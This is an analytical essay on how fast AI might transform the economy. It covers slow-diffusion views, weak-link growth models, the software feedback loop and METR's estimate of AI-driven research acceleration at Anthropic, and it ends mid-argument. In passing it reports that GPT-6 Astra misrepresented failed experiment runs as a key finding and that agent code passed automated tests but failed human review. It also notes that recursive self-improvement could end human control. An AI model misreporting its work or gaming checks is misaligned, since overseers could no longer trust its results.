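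But a warning helps only if people act on it. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, and pointed to Covid, when rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. The AI Futures Project found that its biggest error so far was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, although the group thought that AI had become much more prominent and that the survey might be a poor measure.

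Economic growth is therefore a bad trigger for preparations. If 2027 went as in the scenario, the first estimates of that year's world output would appear in early 2028, when superintelligence already existed. Preparations that take years have to be finished while the economy still looks normal. Christiano's most urgent example is security at AI companies. A developer alarmed by its own system might want to stop and make it safer, but this would be much harder if a rival could steal the system in the meantime.

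## A slow spread over decades

Someone can expect AI to become extremely capable without expecting years of upheaval. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. Their use of "normal" allows for large effects. Narayanan has since compared AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution, so their disagreement with people who expect upheaval is more about speed than about eventual size.

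### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so faster invention alone has little effect. If a method takes one year to invent, two to turn into a product and 15 for firms to reorganise around, AI that made invention instantaneous would cut the total from 18 years to 17.

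People who expect AI to spread slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They found out what worked by trial and error, one industry at a time.

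Turning a method into a product can also be slow. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. In medicine, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but later missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect the disease early.

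Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there will be a moment when AI takes over most work. Once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to other tasks, including some that don't exist yet. They expect people to spend more and more of their time specifying what AI should do and checking the results.

### Their response to the models of 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology. They told readers that their forecast had never depended on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This makes the view hard to test by watching AI improve. A better test is what happens to a job once AI can do most of its tasks.

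Software engineering is the obvious case, since it faces few legal or physical barriers. In a 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in other office jobs, with AI taking any task that people can specify and people doing the work in between, which is essential but hard to describe. The experience of software companies is good evidence that writing code was never the whole job, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could also do the work in between.

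They have changed their emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

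By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They were launching a research organisation, STABL, whose agenda began with how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones.

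Kapoor and Narayanan also object to how companies report AI's successes. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), they examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work alone on some tasks for very long periods.

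The case for slow change now has an explicit exception for full recursive self-improvement. Narayanan thinks people can stay in control of increasingly capable AI as long as enough steps still go through them, but that this kind of self-improvement could end that control. He considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

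The economist Tyler Cowen is enthusiastic about AI but expects it to add little to growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) starts from "cost disease", the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. If televisions keep getting cheaper and nursing care doesn't, more of each household's budget goes to nursing care. Many of these growing sectors are part of the government or depend on its funding, and Cowen doubts they will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

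Tyler Cowen counts government, nonprofits, higher education and much of healthcare among these sectors, which he estimates make up about half of the American economy (TBPN Digest, *Tyler Cowen AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped*, 2026). AI saves their staff a little time, and the staff take part of it as leisure. His central forecast is that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, though he thinks a full point is possible.

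If growth speeds up in only half the economy, that half has to grow one percentage point faster to raise total growth by half a point. Christiano's slow takeoff requires total growth of 19% a year. If the slow half grew at 2%, the other half would have to grow at 36%.

Cowen's estimate has hardly changed. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth, and stressed that this was a guess. He reasoned that the world had gained many educated people and potential researchers, yet American growth was higher in the 1960s than in recent times. He didn't consider half a point trivial. Over 50 years, growth of 2.5% instead of 2% raises an income of $80,000 to almost $275,000 instead of about $215,000.

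Cowen's 2023 and 2026 estimates are close, even though AI improved enormously between them, because he thinks growth is limited by energy, regulation, data and institutions. The stronger AI gets, he says in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". This is a good reason to expect growth to lag well behind AI's abilities, but it isn't enough to put the figure at half a point rather than three.

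### The economics of weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a model on a similar idea, treating production as a chain of tasks in which weak links limit output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, while at infinity they are perfect substitutes, so one can fully replace another.

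In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, and half of its tasks are office work and half are hands-on work. Fifty people do each kind of work, each person supplies one unit a year, and output is 50. AI then makes office work free. If the tasks are perfect complements, output equals the smaller quantity, so it stays at 50 until the office workers retrain. Once all 100 people do hands-on work, output reaches 100 and stops there. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, output is the average of the two quantities, so it keeps rising as AI supplies more office work.

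The table shows output after everyone has moved to hands-on work.

| How the tasks combine | Elasticity | Before AI | AI supplies 10,000 units of office work | AI supplies 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Poor substitutes | 0.5 | 50 | 198 | 200 |
| Borderline case | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 50 | 5,050 | about 500,000 |

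Whenever the elasticity is below one, output has a limit that more office work cannot raise. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a similar example, in which AI makes writing 100 times faster but does not speed up construction, and the economy perhaps only doubles. An elasticity of 0.5 gives almost exactly that result if nobody changes jobs. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at the same elasticity, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

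Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below one, which has some historical support. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) estimates that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Yet American income per person has stayed close to a path of 2% annual growth since 1870, according to a chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

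Weak links don't determine how fast that happens. When tasks are perfect complements, making a share x of them free multiplies output by 1 / (1 − x), as in the simplified version of Davidson's model. If it takes 35 years to make the first half of tasks free, AI adds about two percentage points a year to growth. If it takes ten years, AI adds about seven. Cowen's half a point, kept up for ten years, would correspond to AI making only about 5% of tasks free.

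The disagreement about growth is therefore largely about the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blog's author expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by then. At 13%, output doubles in under six years, so even a model meant to show weak links limiting growth can produce something close to a disruptive interval, though it would start later than most people who expect one think.

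### Erdil's position between the camps

Ege Erdil's forecasts don't fit any one of the three views, because he takes a sudden leap seriously but thinks a longer wait is more likely. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, his median date for full automation was 2040, and he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at roughly 20%. If such an explosion led quickly to full automation, these figures would imply about a 30% chance of full automation between 2029 and 2040, and a 50% chance of it later.

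Ege Erdil used to expect a much longer timeline. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thinks AI will take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while his colleague Barnett expects 10 to 15. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed with Dwarkesh Patel why they thought AGI was about three decades away. They had just left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

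Like the slow camp, Erdil doubts that today's AI abilities will soon amount to a complete worker. But he doesn't share Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will keep finding work AI can't do. A median of 2040 is also only 14 years away, much less time than factories took to make good use of electricity.

### AI that does the adopting

Past technologies spread only as fast as people could learn to use them and raise the money to install them. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but capable AI might be able to do this kind of work itself. It could study how a firm works, rewrite its software, train its staff and manage other AI systems. Once one copy had learned how to reorganise an insurance office, the developer could give that knowledge to all the others. New firms could also use AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

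*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. If a model lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings.

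Narayanan and Kapoor answer parts of this. They argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that privacy rules and commercial secrecy stop AI companies from collecting it all in one place. Many of the remaining limits lie outside AI. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, though the harm from the delay is obvious. They concede that one earlier source of delay has gone. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, whereas new AI abilities reach users as soon as a company releases them.

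The reply is convincing for industries where slow firms lose customers to fast ones. It is weaker for Cowen's sluggish half, because public hospitals and schools rarely close for being slow to adopt software. The reply also depends on AI being able to do nearly all of the work of adoption, since otherwise people would still slow adoption down.

### Policies that are good either way

If the change takes decades, ordinary institutions can handle much of it. Courts can settle who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, regulators can write rules for each industry, and workers can retrain. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Many of the policies they recommend would help even if the upheaval never came. These include technical expertise in government, early warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory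 reporting of AI failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also support stronger safety nets.

Other policies are good only if one view is right. Releasing powerful models openly spreads the means of defence and prevents a few companies from dominating, but it would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautious steps towards openness that governments are ready to reverse.

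The dangers of AI may arrive quickly even if its use spreads slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks even as they delay the benefits, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. In the perfect-complements example, output falls to zero if hands-on work stops, however much free office work is available. Defences against AI-assisted attacks on banks or virology laboratories are therefore urgent even for someone who expects growth of 2.5% for the next 20 years.

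Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments that don't invest in resilience will end up taking emergency measures, which are more burdensome and less effective. But they also describe the American federal government as sclerotic, and say this is partly why it has not invested in resilience so far. Their proposal therefore depends on that government working better than it does now.

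## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

How long a disruptive interval lasts depends largely on how well AI can improve AI. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, AI could go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them within months, and the interval would be short. If improvements instead get much harder to find with each one, AI progress will still be limited by slower work, such as building chip factories and power plants. The interval could then last many years, or the change could be too gradual to count as a distinct interval.

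### How the software feedback loop works

In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI then does that work faster on the same chips. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on what researchers call r, the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software performance is how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and cumulative research effort is all the effort that people and machines have put in so far.

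Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Each time software performance doubles, the chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also takes more research. To double performance once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the extra effort needed grows by that factor each time, while the pace of work only doubles. Dividing one by the other gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

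2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next ones take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the doublings take six months, one year, two years, four years and so on. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes six months.

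| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 20 months |

No real series would go on forever, because software efficiency has a limit and r should fall as researchers approach it. The middle rows matter most. Moving r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement from 12 years to three. Davidson thought software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year in 2023, so 12 years would be no faster than that pace.

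### What researchers know about r

Published estimates fall on both sides of one. Researchers at Epoch AI compared the performance of several kinds of software with the effort put into them, and estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson used 1.25 in his takeoff model. In later work for Forethought, he used a median of 1.2 and treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 0.6 times as long.

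The estimates are this loose partly because nobody records research effort directly, so researchers have to count things like authors or code contributions instead. They also have to decide what caused the progress. If software performance doubles every year while cumulative effort doubles every 15 months, r is 1.25. But if half of that progress came from researchers having more computing power for experiments, r is only about 0.6, which is below the dividing line.

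Experiments are a further constraint, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a pure software loop the number of AI workers grows while the number of chips doesn't. A common simplification is that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. A hundred times as many researchers would then do ten times as much research. Each doubling would take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, so the loop would speed up only if r were above two. At r = 1.2, that ratio is about 1.26, and progress would slow.

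However, better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If that compute falls as quickly as AI labour grows, the original formula applies again, unless the most informative experiments are always the ones at the scale of the largest models. People outside the leading companies have very little data for settling this, so evidence from inside one is especially valuable.

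### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

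The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

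Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably see an unchanged rate of progress apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. But the scores of Anthropic's internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

A faster rate could have other causes, such as more staff or more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The AI Futures Project calculated the same figure when it revised its forecasts.

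Readers have to trust METR on much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it did this to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

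METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some by criticising redactions. In its favour, the result was larger than well-informed outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster, but the claim that AI is the main reason relies much more on METR's judgement.

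The assessment doesn't estimate r. People still do much of the research at Anthropic, and the company keeps adding chips, so neither condition of the simple formula holds. The finding most relevant to r is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

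### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers get done, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The estimate starts with effective compute, which grows through both better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must grow three times as fast as before. If software used to contribute twice as much as training compute, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

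If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, which means four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic now get about ten times as much done as they would without AI. This is closer to giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day than to giving each one nine assistants, because ten people rarely do ten times the work of one.

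Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this estimate but only weakly supports it. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

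The amount of code a company writes is another possible measure. Thomas Kwa built a model that infers the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers from the company's reported code output, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One person discussing the model said they could now try out more product ideas in code, but found good ones about as often as before. Code output can therefore rise much faster than useful results.

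Cotra's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since it rests on a rough rule for combining labour and experiments. Still, if AI has doubled the pace of progress while hardware grows as before, it must have more than doubled the speed of researchers' work. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same rough rule makes compounding harder, because it assumes that as AI labour grows, it runs short of computing power for experiments.

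### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to measure the speed-up, because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The company would meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if it observed or expected progress at twice the baseline rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase.

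In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that they carried little risk of catastrophe.

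On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier and judged, with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two positions are compatible because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5.2 is far from being able to replace its research staff.

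Acting on expectations is sensible here because a model's benchmark scores reflect research that is months old by the time they are available. Anthropic admitted in its filing of November 2 that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic has not announced which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

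### Longer tasks and faster developers

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, which doesn't depend on any company's internal data, is the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time. METR estimates this using the time skilled people take to do the same tasks. From 2019 to 2024 this length doubled about every seven months. When METR updated its method in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

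By February 2026 the task length had reached about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same model succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes, so the 12-hour figure is a poor guide to which tasks people can hand over without checking the results. If the length kept doubling at the same pace, it would reach around 60 hours by December, or a week and a half of full-time work.

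METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to show whether that has happened. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its abilities. As the newsletter Understanding AI explained, this means the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of people's work.

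A better way to find out whether AI makes people faster is to let them use it only on randomly chosen tasks. METR (2025) did this with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had sped them up. This is a good reason to be suspicious of every self-reported speed-up, including the 12-fold one reported by Anthropic's staff. METR also found that code written by an AI agent often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

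Those results are for AI tools from early 2025. In newer data from METR (2026), programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less time, and that interval also included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the speedup, because AI had become so useful that many programmers held back tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without it.

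A task that takes 18% less time is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, far below Cotra's ten. Better models probably explain part of the gap, since the trial data came from late 2025 and early 2026. The trials also measured one person doing one task, while researchers at an AI company can run many agents at once, using models that nobody outside the company has. But no trial of this kind has found anything close to a tenfold speed-up. A new trial would be more useful than another survey, though it would need a different design because fewer and fewer programmers are willing to work without AI.

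### The tasks that AI still fails

Epoch AI instead tested whether AI could do its staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Reviewers grade the output by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six leading models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

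Some of the failures were in AI research itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

AI can fail Epoch AI's test on a task and still save a person a great deal of time, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding that AI has greatly accelerated research at Anthropic. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write. If AI produces a flawed draft that the person can correct in one hour, the person works ten times as fast, even though the AI failed the test. If finding the flaws takes 11 hours, AI slows the person down, as happened in METR's 2025 trial. Epoch AI's scores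 don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they measure the quality of the AI's work and not the time people need to correct it.

The two organisations also agree more than their headlines suggest. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. Both found that AI is strongest on well-specified tasks. AI research has unusually many of these, since much of it is writing code, running experiments and trying to raise a score. A company can give that work to AI while its staff choose what to try and interpret the results.

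Epoch AI's test has a built-in bias towards finding no automation. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the staff remove each task that AI masters, the models will keep failing the rest until few tasks are left.

But the test is also a reason to be careful with METR's main estimate of 1.9. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. The index evidently misses something that matters for research, and METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of it. Progress on the work that people still do at Anthropic could be slower than progress on the index. It could also be faster, since the top score in October's round was only 65%, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

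Some people expect AI to advance quickly in AI research because it has done so in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and the change is due in large part to AI's progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about the parts of AI research where a computer can check the answer, as it can check a proof. It is weaker evidence about choosing which experiments deserve scarce computing power, because the only way to check those choices is to run the experiments.

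As long as people make those choices, the choices are a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, and they limit the speed of the loop. Once AI makes the choices too, r and the supply of chips determine the pace. The length of the disruptive interval therefore depends partly on how long AI stays at the present stage, in which it greatly helps researchers but can't replace them. METR's assessment suggests that this stage began around late 2025. If Patel's forecast for AI researchers is right, it will last about three years in all.

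## Whether AI research labour speeds up technology in general

Faster AI research would not by itself transform the physical world, because medicines, weapons and power plants come from other kinds of research, much of it done in laboratories and workshops. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI able to replace researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, a rate above ten on Cotra's measure of takeoff. They expect this even without a software feedback loop.

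### A century compressed into ten years

To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had all arrived in the ten years after 1925. People first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

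If events came ten times faster, people would have less time to think and negotiate about each one, because human brains would still run at their usual speed. It would be like a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

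Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the FDA must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times faster, a one-month delay would hold up as much progress as a ten-month delay does now.

The thought experiment shows why a tenfold acceleration would be dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect one. People who expect AI to spread slowly could also fairly object that technologies such as hospital software can't overwhelm people who haven't adopted them yet. But weapons can, because a government has to respond to a rival's new missile whether or not it has one of its own.

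### The calculation

The case for expecting the acceleration rests on a comparison of growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4%. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it could stand in for, grows for two reasons. AI models become cheaper to run. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a fall of roughly ten times a year. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in the number of AI researchers that companies could run:

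10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year

This growth matters little until AI reaches parity, the point at which it contributes as much research as all human researchers together. Suppose AI companies start with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, and the world has about ten million human researchers. If AI research effort grows 25-fold each year, it matches the human total in about 17 months. The decade in "a century in a decade" starts soon after parity rather than in 2025.

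MacAskill and Moorhouse also work out a slower case, in which no software feedback loop begins and growth continues only until it reaches limits such as the electricity supply. Over ten years, the computing power used for training rises 10,000-fold, training algorithms become 1,000 times as efficient, and the computing power for running models rises 10,000-fold. Multiplied together, these increase AI research effort a hundred-billion-fold, or nearly 13-fold a year.

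A hundred billion times the effort would produce far less than a hundred billion times the progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and the easiest ideas go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects with a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 / A^2.4

If research effort, S, grows by 4% a year, technology settles into growing by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that rate, or 12.5% a year. To reach that pace at once, S^0.75 must rise tenfold, so S must rise about 21.5-fold. To keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find, S must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, S has to grow slightly more in total, roughly doubling every year.

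In the most cautious case for the decade after parity, training runs stop growing and AI research effort rises only ten-million-fold, far less than 10^11-fold. According to the model, this still produces more than 300 years of progress.

### How the inputs have changed

The tenfold gain in efficiency is the weakest of these early-2025 inputs, because it measures a fall in price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on a test of AI ability fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Some of the fall came from competition between AI companies, which doesn't let anyone run more copies on the same chips. Some came from cheaper chips, which the growth in computing power already includes, so multiplying that growth by the efficiency gain counts them twice. After removing both effects, Gundlach and colleagues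 estimated that better algorithms raise efficiency about threefold a year.

A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper implies almost the same number. They cite an estimate that doubling a model's running efficiency takes four times as much effective training compute. At that rate, tenfold growth in effective training compute would improve running efficiency by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

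The estimate for computing power has held up better. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the amount of text the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year.

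| | Early-2025 input | Newer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of running models | 10 times a year | about 3 times a year |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times a year | 2.5 to 3.4 times a year |
| AI research effort | 25 times a year | 7.5 to 10 times a year |

The argument still holds comfortably after this correction. With growth of 7.5 times a year, the 100,000 AI researchers would need about 27 months, instead of 17, to match human researchers. After that, the model requires research effort to double each year, which growth in computing power alone would achieve if it continued for a decade.

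The growth in AI research labour may not continue. Growth in the computing power of new chips has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Research also competes with every other use of AI for computing power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that its share stays constant. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI-generated text grows about tenfold a year, much faster than the capacity to produce it.

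The calculation also assumes that each copy can do a researcher's whole job, including choosing which experiments to run. If the system chooses poorly, running a million copies will produce many poor experiments.

### Whether thinking is enough

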